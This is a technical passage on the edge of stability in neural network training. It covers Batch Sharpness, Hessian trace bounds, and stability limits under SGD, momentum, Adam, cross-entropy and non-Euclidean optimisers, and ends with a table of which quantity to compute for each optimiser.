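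Schmid and Murray tested the equations on a small network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s. They started 256 runs from the same point and followed them for 200 steps. Including C improved the prediction of the average path, especially for small batches. The predicted total variance was within 10% of the measured value at low and moderate noise, but the equations were inaccurate when a few extreme runs dominated the average. Their networks had at most a few thousand parameters, so the results may not apply to large networks.

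### Batch Sharpness

Batch Sharpness measures the curvature that each step actually meets:

Batch Sharpness = E[g_BᵀH_B g_B] / E[‖g_B‖²]

Here H_B is the Hessian of the loss on the same mini-batch that supplies the gradient g_B. A step changes the loss on that mini-batch by about −η‖g_B‖² + ½η²g_BᵀH_B g_B. This estimate is negative on average exactly when η is below 2/Batch Sharpness. In the example where every data point has curvature 1, Batch Sharpness is 1 at any step size, so noise alone does not make a stable run look unstable.

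Andreyev and Beneventano proved that if Batch Sharpness exceeds 2/η by more than a small margin, the expected squared length of the mini-batch gradients initially grows exponentially, even when λmax is below 2/η.

"Edge of Stochastic Stability: Revisiting the Edge of Stability for SGD" reports experiments with a fully connected network, a five-layer convolutional network and a 14-layer ResNet, each trained on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images with squared loss and a constant step size η. Across the batch sizes and step sizes tested, Batch Sharpness rose and then hovered around 2/η. The same pattern appeared with 32,000 images and with SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. The paper calls this regime the edge of stochastic stability.

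To test whether Batch Sharpness governs stability or merely happens to settle at 2/η, they changed the settings partway through training:

- After a larger step size or a smaller batch, the loss spiked, Batch Sharpness settled near the new 2/η, and λmax fell.
- After a smaller step size or a larger batch, Batch Sharpness began a new climb to 2/η. λmax also rose, but in the runs with a smaller step size it ended lower than if training had used that step size from the start.

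The spikes are strong evidence against λmax as the limiting quantity, because λmax was below 2/η before and after the change. Spikes followed the change only if Batch Sharpness had already reached 2/η. They also occurred without any intervention when SGD happened to draw a series of unusually sharp mini-batches.

λmax settled at a lower level with smaller batches in every setting they tested. Above some batch size it approached the full-batch value. The gap between λmax and 2/η did not follow a power law in the batch size, and Andreyev and Beneventano argue that no formula based on batch size alone can predict it because it depends on the path of training. Their experiments cover only image classification, so they leave open whether language models behave in the same way.

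### From Batch Sharpness to the trace

Batch Sharpness has a simple link to the trace when SGD uses one example per step and the model has a single output and squared loss. The gradient on example i is rᵢgᵢ, where rᵢ is the residual and gᵢ the output gradient. Near an interpolating minimum, H_i is close to gᵢgᵢᵀ. Substituting these into the definition gives

Batch Sharpness ≈ Σ rᵢ²‖gᵢ‖⁴ / Σ rᵢ²‖gᵢ‖².

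This is a weighted average of the squared gradient lengths ‖gᵢ‖², with weights rᵢ²‖gᵢ‖². If all the output gradients have the same length, it equals tr(G) regardless of the residuals. In that case, a plateau at 2/η means that the trace has settled at its limit for single-sample SGD.

If the lengths differ but are unrelated to the residuals, Batch Sharpness is mean(‖gᵢ‖⁴)/tr(G), which is at least tr(G). Requiring it to be at most 2/η gives the fourth-power condition from the section on single-sample SGD.

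When the residuals do depend on the gradient lengths, Batch Sharpness can be higher or lower than the trace. In the earlier example of 1,000 orthogonal gradients, one with a squared length of 1,000 and the rest with 1, the trace is about 2. If all the residuals are the same size, Batch Sharpness is about 500. If the model fits the example with the long gradient perfectly, Batch Sharpness is 1. If only that example has an error, it is 1,000, which gives the exact stability limit of 0.002. Batch Sharpness therefore reflects an instability once the error is growing in the unstable direction, but it may not do so earlier.

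For larger batches, suppose that the residuals average zero and are unrelated to one another and to the gradients. With independently drawn examples, the same calculation gives

Batch Sharpness ≈ [mean(‖gᵢ‖⁴) + (B − 1)‖G‖F²] / (B·tr(G)).

When the residuals are unrelated, Batch Sharpness is at least tr(G)/B, so a plateau at 2/η implies that the trace is at most about 2B/η. The bound becomes less informative as B grows. For the worked spectrum, tr(G)/B falls from 1,313 at B = 1 to 41 at B = 32 and 10 at B = 128, well below the λmax of 100. With large batches, the residuals also stop being unrelated, because they align with the oscillation as it grows along the top eigenvector, and Batch Sharpness moves towards λmax.

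With k outputs, the per-sample Hessian can have k non-zero eigenvalues, and Batch Sharpness for single examples is a weighted average of them. If the eigenvalues are all equal, Batch Sharpness is tr(G)/k, so a plateau at 2/η corresponds to a trace of 2k/η. If one eigenvalue dominates and the residuals line up with its direction, the trace at the plateau is about 2/η. For a ten-class classifier with per-sample traces of similar size, η·tr(G) could be anywhere from 2 to 20 at the plateau, or higher if the residuals were mostly in the flatter output directions.

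### Why λmax settles below 2/η

Liao and colleagues explain the lower λmax by adding gradient noise to the self-stabilisation equations. Let σ² be the variance of the mini-batch gradient along the top eigenvector. The displacement x now receives a random kick at each step, so its mean square follows

E[xₜ₊₁²] = (1 + ηy)²·E[xₜ²] + η²σ².

For λmax to stay constant on average, E[x²] must equal 2α/β, as without noise. But the noise keeps adding to x², so the first term has to shrink it, which requires y to be negative. Solving for a small y gives the gap between 2/η and λmax:

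gap = ηβσ² / (4α).

Since σ² is inversely proportional to the batch size, the gap should be too.

The derivation assumes that only one eigenvalue is near the edge, that α, β and the top eigenvector stay constant, and that x² and y are uncorrelated. It also assumes that the noise is small and only adds to the gradient, so the curvature along the top eigenvector is the same for every mini-batch.

They tested the formula on networks trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with squared loss and η = 0.01, so 2/η was 200. The full-batch value of λmax was above 200, so they measured the gap from that value.

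| Network | λmax, full batch | λmax, batch size 50 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, tanh units | 207.8 | 190.8 | 17 |
| Convolutional | 202 | 131 | 71 |

In the fully connected network, the gap was proportional to B^−1.27, compared with the predicted B^−1. Liao and colleagues call this good agreement, but between batch sizes of 50 and 1,000 the gap shrank about 40-fold, from 17 to 0.4, rather than the predicted 20-fold. The product βσ², rescaled to match the gap at one batch size, tracked it across the others. The absolute size of the prediction is less certain because it depends heavily on the method used to measure α.

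A competing explanation is that the curvature varies between mini-batches. Let κ be the variance of the per-sample curvature along the top eigenvector, divided by λmax². Schmid and Murray find that the variance along this eigenvector stays finite only if λmax is below about

2 / (η(1 + κ/B)).

At a minimum of the loss, this is the top-eigenvector condition from the section on batch size. Elsewhere, their formula has a second term, which comes from the interaction of gradient noise with the third derivative of the loss. That term changed the threshold by less than 1% in the network they tested.

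The two explanations are hard to tell apart by varying the batch size, because under both the gap is roughly proportional to 1/B when B is much larger than κ. For κ alone to explain the gaps in the table, it would have to be about 4.5 for the fully connected network and 27 for the convolutional one. The standard deviation of the curvature across examples would then be about two and five times its mean, respectively, which is possible if a few examples are much sharper than the rest. Varying the step size is more informative because, with everything else fixed, doubling η doubles the gap in Liao and colleagues' formula and halves it in Schmid and Murray's.

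Andreyev and Beneventano's experiments with artificial noise support varying curvature over additive noise as the main reason λmax stays below 2/η under SGD. At a batch size of 16, λmax stayed well below 2/η both under SGD and under a method that gave the training examples random weights at each step, which also makes the curvature vary. When they instead added random noise to full-batch gradients, λmax rose to about 2/η. Isotropic noise has little of its variance along the top eigenvector, so the experiment with isotropic noise is a weak test of Liao and colleagues' formula. However, Andreyev and Beneventano report that added noise failed to keep λmax well below 2/η even when it had the same covariance as SGD's noise, which is hard to explain if additive noise is the main cause.

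The two effects can operate together, and Schmid and Murray's equations contain both. In their view, the sharpest direction alone doesn't fully account for SGD's behavior, because noise also spreads the parameters along other directions, and this spread affects λmax. Their threshold is for mean-square stability, but typical runs can stay bounded somewhat beyond it. Where training settles between the two limits is still an open question.

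### Measurements of the trace during training

Some researchers have tracked the Hessian trace during training, but the main experiments on Batch Sharpness did not include it. Andreyev and Beneventano compared Batch Sharpness with λmax and Gradient-Noise Interaction. Liao and colleagues measured λmax, Batch Sharpness and the quantities in their formula.

Wu and Su tracked tr(G) in the two-layer ReLU experiment described earlier. They point out that stability cannot explain why tr(G) fell throughout the run, since stability only limits where training can settle. Agarwala and Pennington tracked their trace estimate, described in the previous section, in larger networks. Both studies came out before Andreyev and Beneventano introduced Batch Sharpness, so neither compares the trace with that measure.

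The predicted link between the trace and the plateau of Batch Sharpness is therefore based on the algebra above and on separate experiments. A direct test would take little compute for a single-output model with squared loss and one example per step, because near an interpolating minimum the trace and Batch Sharpness depend only on the residuals and the lengths of the output gradients.

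## Adjusting for momentum, adaptive optimisers and cross-entropy

The stability limits so far apply to plain gradient descent and SGD, mostly with squared loss. Momentum changes the threshold that the curvature is compared with, adaptive optimisers change the matrix used to measure curvature, and cross-entropy can make the curvature approach zero late in training.

### Momentum with the full batch

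Heavy-ball momentum adds a fraction β of the previous step to each new one:

vₜ₊₁ = βvₜ − η∇L(θₜ)

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + vₜ₊₁

Along an eigenvector of H with eigenvalue λ, the error x therefore follows

xₜ₊₁ = (1 + β − ηλ)xₜ − βxₜ₋₁.

Solutions of the form rᵗ satisfy r² − (1 + β − ηλ)r + β = 0, and the error shrinks if both roots are smaller than 1 in absolute value. The product of the roots is β, so complex roots both have absolute value √β and are harmless. A real root can only reach absolute value 1 at r = 1, which requires ηλ = 0, or at r = −1, which requires ηλ = 2(1 + β). Full-batch training is therefore stable up to

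λmax = 2(1 + β)/η.

At the common setting β = 0.9, the stability limit is 3.8/η, almost twice the limit without momentum. The limit is higher because the gradient changes sign at every step near it, so the accumulated gradients partly cancel and each step is only 1/(1 + β) times as long as without momentum. When the gradient keeps its sign, its contributions instead add up to 1/(1 − β) = 10 times a single step.

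Some implementations of momentum multiply each new gradient by 1 − β, which raises the limit to 2(1 + β)/((1 − β)η), or 38/η at β = 0.9. Nesterov momentum, which evaluates the gradient after applying the momentum step, has a limit of 2(1 + β)/((1 + 2β)η). At β = 0.9 this is 1.36/η, which is lower than the limit for plain gradient descent.

In their 2021 work on the edge of stability, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues also tested the heavy-ball and Nesterov limits at η = 0.01 and several values of β. In each run λmax rose to the predicted limit and levelled off. If H has no negative eigenvalues, its trace is still an upper bound on λmax, so η·tr(H) ≤ 2(1 + β) guarantees stability for the heavy-ball method.

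### Momentum with mini-batches

Momentum lowers the curvature limit for small batches and raises it for large ones. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* reports that Batch Sharpness, the curvature of the mini-batch loss along its own gradient, settles near 2(1 − β)/η for small batches and near 2(1 + β)/η for large ones. At η = 0.01 and β = 0.9, those levels are 20 and 380, which are 0.1 and 1.9 times the level of 200 for SGD without momentum.

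The paper's formula for one parameter shows how the regimes connect. If the mini-batch curvature has mean a and variance σ², the largest step size for mean-square stability satisfies

1/η = a/(2(1 + β)) + σ²/(2a(1 − β)).

The first term is the full-batch limit. The second comes from variation between mini-batches, which momentum amplifies. The table applies the formula to the earlier case with curvatures 1 and 3, assuming the examples in each mini-batch are drawn independently.

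| Batch size | Limit on η, no momentum | Limit on η, β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| 16 | 0.98 | 1.47 |
| Full batch | 1 | 1.9 |

The formula also gives a corrected trace limit. If the output gradients are orthogonal and equally long, the formula applies along each one separately, with σ²/a = (tr(H) − λmax)/B. When batches are small and the effective rank is large, the second term dominates and the trace can be at most about 2B(1 − β)/η. At β = 0.9, this is a tenth of the limit for plain SGD.

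Under the same assumptions, momentum raises the stable step size only when the batch size B exceeds (1 + β)/(1 − β) times the effective rank minus one. At β = 0.9 the multiplier is 19, so an effective rank of 400 would require a batch of about 7,600. Adding momentum to stabilise a small-batch run may therefore make it less stable.

Changes made partway through training support this. In a run with a batch size of 16 and η = 0.004, raising β from 0.9 to 0.95 made the loss spike. This is consistent with the small-batch limit, which falls from 50 to 25. The full-batch limit rises from 950 to 975, so by that formula training should have become slightly more stable.

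The evidence comes from experiments with squared loss on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, using networks no larger than ResNet-18. On the 8,000-image subset of CIFAR-10, "small" meant a batch of at most 16, and according to the paper, much practical CIFAR-10 training falls between the two regimes. No theorem shows that momentum SGD diverges when it crosses these Batch Sharpness levels, although a theorem of this kind exists for plain SGD, so the levels are weaker evidence for a particular run.

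### Adam and the preconditioned Hessian

Adam gives each parameter its own step size. It keeps a running average νⱼ of the squared gradient for parameter j and divides that parameter's update by pⱼ = √νⱼ + ε, where ε is a small constant. If P is the diagonal matrix of these divisors, and we hold it fixed and ignore momentum, the error follows

δₜ₊₁ = (I − ηP⁻¹H)δₜ.

So the preconditioned Hessian, P⁻¹H, replaces H. It has the same eigenvalues as the symmetric matrix P^(−1/2)HP^(−1/2), which is the Hessian of the loss with respect to the rescaled parameters when each parameter is multiplied by √pⱼ. The largest of these eigenvalues is the preconditioned sharpness.

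Adam's momentum, with coefficient β₁, uses the version that multiplies each new gradient by 1 − β₁. The limit on the preconditioned sharpness is therefore

2(1 + β₁)/((1 − β₁)η),

which is 38/η at β₁ = 0.9. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) reaches the same condition by treating momentum and the per-parameter scaling as two preconditioners.

The derivation freezes P, but Adam updates it at every step. Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability*, found that the frozen limit still works well. In full-batch training of a fully connected network on CIFAR-10, the preconditioned sharpness settled near the limit across a range of step sizes and values of β₁, even when β₂, which controls how slowly νⱼ changes, was as low as 0.9. Convolutional and residual networks behaved similarly, although at extremely small step sizes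 the preconditioned sharpness stayed below the limit.

The sharpness of the raw Hessian kept rising in these runs. At small step sizes, crossing the limit made the gradients oscillate and grow, which increased the divisors pⱼ and brought the preconditioned sharpness back down. Adam could then move into more sharply curved regions. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) suggests that this ability, along with the higher limit from momentum, may explain why Adam is so forgiving. The raw trace of an Adam-trained network can therefore be far too large for plain gradient descent at the same step size without indicating instability under Adam.

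Crossing the limit can still harm training. Ramasinghe and colleagues found that loss spikes in large transformers coincided with surges in preconditioned sharpness. The frozen limit also leaves out β₂, which affects how instability develops. Tang, Chen and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Quadratic Loss*, trained a small transformer on modular division and found recurring spikes when 1 − β₂ was below about 2.2(1 − β₁)^0.92. At β₁ = 0.9, this condition holds for any β₂ above roughly 0.73, including the usual 0.999.

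Cohen and colleagues found that smaller batches lower the preconditioned sharpness of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. If the small-batch result for momentum carries over to Adam with P frozen, the limit on preconditioned Batch Sharpness would be 2/η, one-nineteenth of the full-batch limit. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* leaves Adam to future work, so this is a guess.

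### When the raw trace ranks two points wrongly

The two-parameter model with loss ½(uw − 1)² shows how badly the raw trace can mislead under Adam. At a minimum the trace is u² + w², and it equals λmax. The gradient is the residual times w for u, and the residual times u for w. If recent residuals had a root mean square of ρ, Adam's divisors are about ρw and ρu, so

tr(P⁻¹H) = w²/(ρw) + u²/(ρu) = (u + w)/ρ.

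This also equals the preconditioned sharpness, because the matrix has only one non-zero eigenvalue. Suppose the residuals have recently been small near (1, 1) and large near (10, 0.1):

| Minimum | ρ | tr(H) | tr(P⁻¹H) | Gradient descent limit on η | Adam limit on η |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.01 | 2 | 200 | 1 | 0.19 |
| (10, 0.1) | 1 | 100.01 | 10.1 | 0.02 | 3.8 |

The second minimum has 50 times the trace of the first, but Adam can use a step size 20 times as large there. Even if the residuals were equal, Adam would reduce the 50-fold difference between the minima to a fivefold one.

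The trace tr(P⁻¹H), the sum of Hⱼⱼ/pⱼ over all parameters, bounds the preconditioned sharpness. If H has no negative eigenvalues, full-batch Adam with P frozen is stable when η·tr(P⁻¹H) is below 38 (at β₁ = 0.9). Random-sign probes can still estimate this trace. Dividing entry j of each probe by √pⱼ gives a vector y, and the average of yᵀHy over probes is the estimate.

Parameters that have received almost no gradient can inflate the trace of P⁻¹H. Their divisor is close to ε, often 10⁻⁸, so a diagonal entry of H of only 10⁻⁶ would add 100 to the sum. The effective rank of H also does not reliably indicate the slack in this trace, so the effective rank has to be measured again for P⁻¹H.

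### One threshold for every optimiser?

*Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Operates at the Edge of Stability* (Islamov, Crawshaw and colleagues, 2026) defines a generalised sharpness for methods that measure step length in any chosen norm. It is the largest value of dᵀHd over directions d of length 1 in that norm, and its threshold is always 2/η. The Euclidean norm gives λmax, and a preconditioned norm gives the preconditioned sharpness.

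For ℓ∞-descent, the trace is a lower bound on the generalised sharpness instead of an upper bound. This method moves every parameter by the same distance, against the sign of its gradient, and its generalised sharpness is the maximum of dᵀHd over vectors d whose largest entry is 1 in absolute value. Random-sign vectors satisfy this constraint, and dᵀHd averages to tr(H) over them, so the maximum is at least tr(H). In the bowl from the first section, λmax is 4, the trace is 6 and the generalised sharpness is 8. A trace above 2/η therefore means that ℓ∞-descent on the quadratic approximation diverges from some starting points, but a trace below 2/η does not guarantee convergence.

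For this norm, the generalised sharpness is in general intractable to compute exactly, so Islamov and colleagues approximate it from several random starts. On the full CIFAR-10 dataset, the estimate settled near 2/η, while λmax stayed well below it.

Even an exact value of the generalised sharpness would not always determine whether non-Euclidean gradient descent converges. Zaika and Shumaylov (2026), in *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Has Many Edges of Stability*, prove that, among smooth norms, only those that come from an inner product have a single sharp step-size threshold on every quadratic. For other norms, descent with a step size above 2/(generalised sharpness) can converge from some starting points and diverge from others. In one of their two-parameter examples, the thresholds are 4/3 and 2, and between them descent converges from about a third of the starting directions.

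Muon, which equalises the singular values of each weight matrix's update, illustrates this difficulty in practice. In *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability*, Čović, Lipshitz and colleagues (2026) found that Muon trains stably on CIFAR-10 above the threshold that bounds Adam. They did not determine Muon's exact limit.

A second approach keeps the largest eigenvalue and corrects for the optimiser's memory. Lee and Lee (2026), in *The Road Taken*, write the condition as ηSΓ ≤ 2, where S is the sharpness, preconditioned if necessary, and Γ depends on how the optimiser combines past gradients. For heavy-ball momentum, Γ is 1/(1 + β). They divided ηSΓ by 2, so that 1 marks the predicted limit, and measured it in full-batch training of a small network:

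| Optimiser | Measured ηSΓ/2 |
|---|---|
| Heavy ball | 0.95 |
| Adam | 0.96 |
| Gradient descent | 0.90 to 1.62, rising with η |
| AdaGrad | up to 21 |

The formula is accurate for heavy-ball momentum and Adam in this network, but useless as a prediction for AdaGrad, which divides each parameter's update by the square root of the sum of its past squared gradients.

Lee and Lee's remedy is to use the curvature along the step that the optimiser actually takes. Their "realized" edge is

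1 + ΔL/(η·gᵀu),

where g is the gradient, the update is −ηu, and ΔL is the change in loss. It needs no Hessian–vector products, and it stays near 1 for most of the optimisers. But for a step that points downhill it equals 1 exactly when the loss does not change, so a value near 1 largely restates that the loss has stopped falling steadily. It is a cheap monitor for a full-batch run, and a poor way to decide in advance whether a new step size is safe.

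The formula did better in a large-batch test without preconditioning. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (Lee and Lee, 2026) compared ten optimisers at a batch size of 4,096. Below the edge, the optimisers' final losses and sharpness were almost the same once the step size included the total gain from momentum, which is 1/(1 − β) for the heavy-ball method. They differed only near the edge, where Γ determined the sharpness.

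### Why cross-entropy curvature shrinks

For a two-class model with one output, let pᵢ be the probability that the model gives to the correct class of example i. The second derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the output is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), so the Gauss–Newton matrix has trace

tr(G) = (1/n) Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)‖gᵢ‖².

Raising every pᵢ from 0.9 to 0.999 cuts this trace 90-fold if the output gradients gᵢ stay the same. With more classes, the matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ replaces p(1 − p), and it also goes to zero as the prediction becomes certain. Tang and colleagues prove that the whole Hessian goes to zero if every prediction approaches its correct label while the first and second derivatives of the outputs stay bounded.

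Cohen and colleagues' 2021 experiments show the effect. They trained the same small network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with each loss, using a step size small enough to avoid the edge of stability:

| Curve | During most of training | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| λmax, squared loss | Rises after a brief early dip | Still rising |
| λmax, cross-entropy | Rises | Falls |

In a separate cross-entropy run, the largest eigenvalue of G without the probability factors kept rising until the end of the run, while λmax fell. The network's outputs had become more sensitive to the weights, and λmax fell only because the network's growing confidence shrank the probability factors.

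A small trace at the end of such a run is therefore weak evidence that the step size was safe earlier. The peak can be far above the values at the start and end. In a VGG network that Cohen and colleagues trained with extremely small steps, λmax climbed from 6.3 to 2,227.6, which lowers the step-size limit for gradient descent from 0.32 to 0.0009.

### No minimum to linearise around

Cross-entropy is positive for any finite output. Once a network classifies every example correctly, scaling up its last layer usually lowers the loss further, so the loss approaches zero without reaching it. Linear stability describes behaviour near a minimum, which may not exist in this case. Weight decay can restore a finite minimum, as can contradictory labels, which no model could fit with certainty.

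When a loss has no minimum, gradient descent can keep lowering it even if the trace condition is violated. For example, the loss log(1 + e⁻ʷ) has curvature ¼ at w = 0, so η = 10 gives η·tr(H) = 2.5, above the limit of 2. Yet one step moves w from 0 to 5 and cuts the loss from 0.69 to 0.007, and later steps keep lowering it.

False reassurance is the more dangerous error. Tang and colleagues measured the loss along Adam's update direction just before spikes and found a narrow quadratic region with steep walls. In their simplified model, moving a distance s from the lowest point raises the loss by

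L₀(e^((σs)²/2) − 1),

where L₀ is the loss at that point and σ measures how differently the examples' outputs respond to the move. The curvature at the bottom is L₀σ², so it shrinks with the loss. The width of the quadratic region is about 1/σ, which does not grow as the loss shrinks.

For the modular-division transformer, 1/σ was about 4.4 × 10⁻⁶ and a typical update was 6.3 × 10⁻⁶. With these values, the loss model predicts 1.8 times the quadratic's loss increase for a displacement of one update, and 16 times for two. In all six settings tested, the walls were much steeper than a quadratic, with the loss growing roughly as the 6.5th to 10.9th power of distance.

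### Which quantity to compute

With squared loss, the table below can be used directly near a minimum. With cross-entropy, the same quantities apply locally, but they need to be measured repeatedly throughout training, with the probability factors included. Evaluating the loss one and two typical updates away along the update direction is also useful. If the loss rises much faster than the curvature predicts, neither the trace nor λmax is reliable evidence that the step size is stable.

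| Optimiser | Quantity to compute | Limit | Use of the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy ball, full batch (β = 0 for gradient descent) | λmax | 2(1 + β)/η | tr(H) below the limit guarantees stability |
| Nesterov, full batch | λmax | 2(1 + β)/((1 + 2β)η) | Same |
| Heavy ball, small batches | Batch Sharpness | About 2(1 − β)/η | For one output, tr(G)/B well above the limit suggests instability |
| Adam, full batch | Largest eigenvalue of P⁻¹H | 2(1 + β₁)/((1 − β₁)η) | tr(P⁻¹H) below the limit guarantees stability with P frozen |
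| ℓ∞-descent, full batch | Generalised sharpness | 2/η | tr(H) above the limit proves that some starting points diverge |
| Muon | No established quantity | Unknown | None known |
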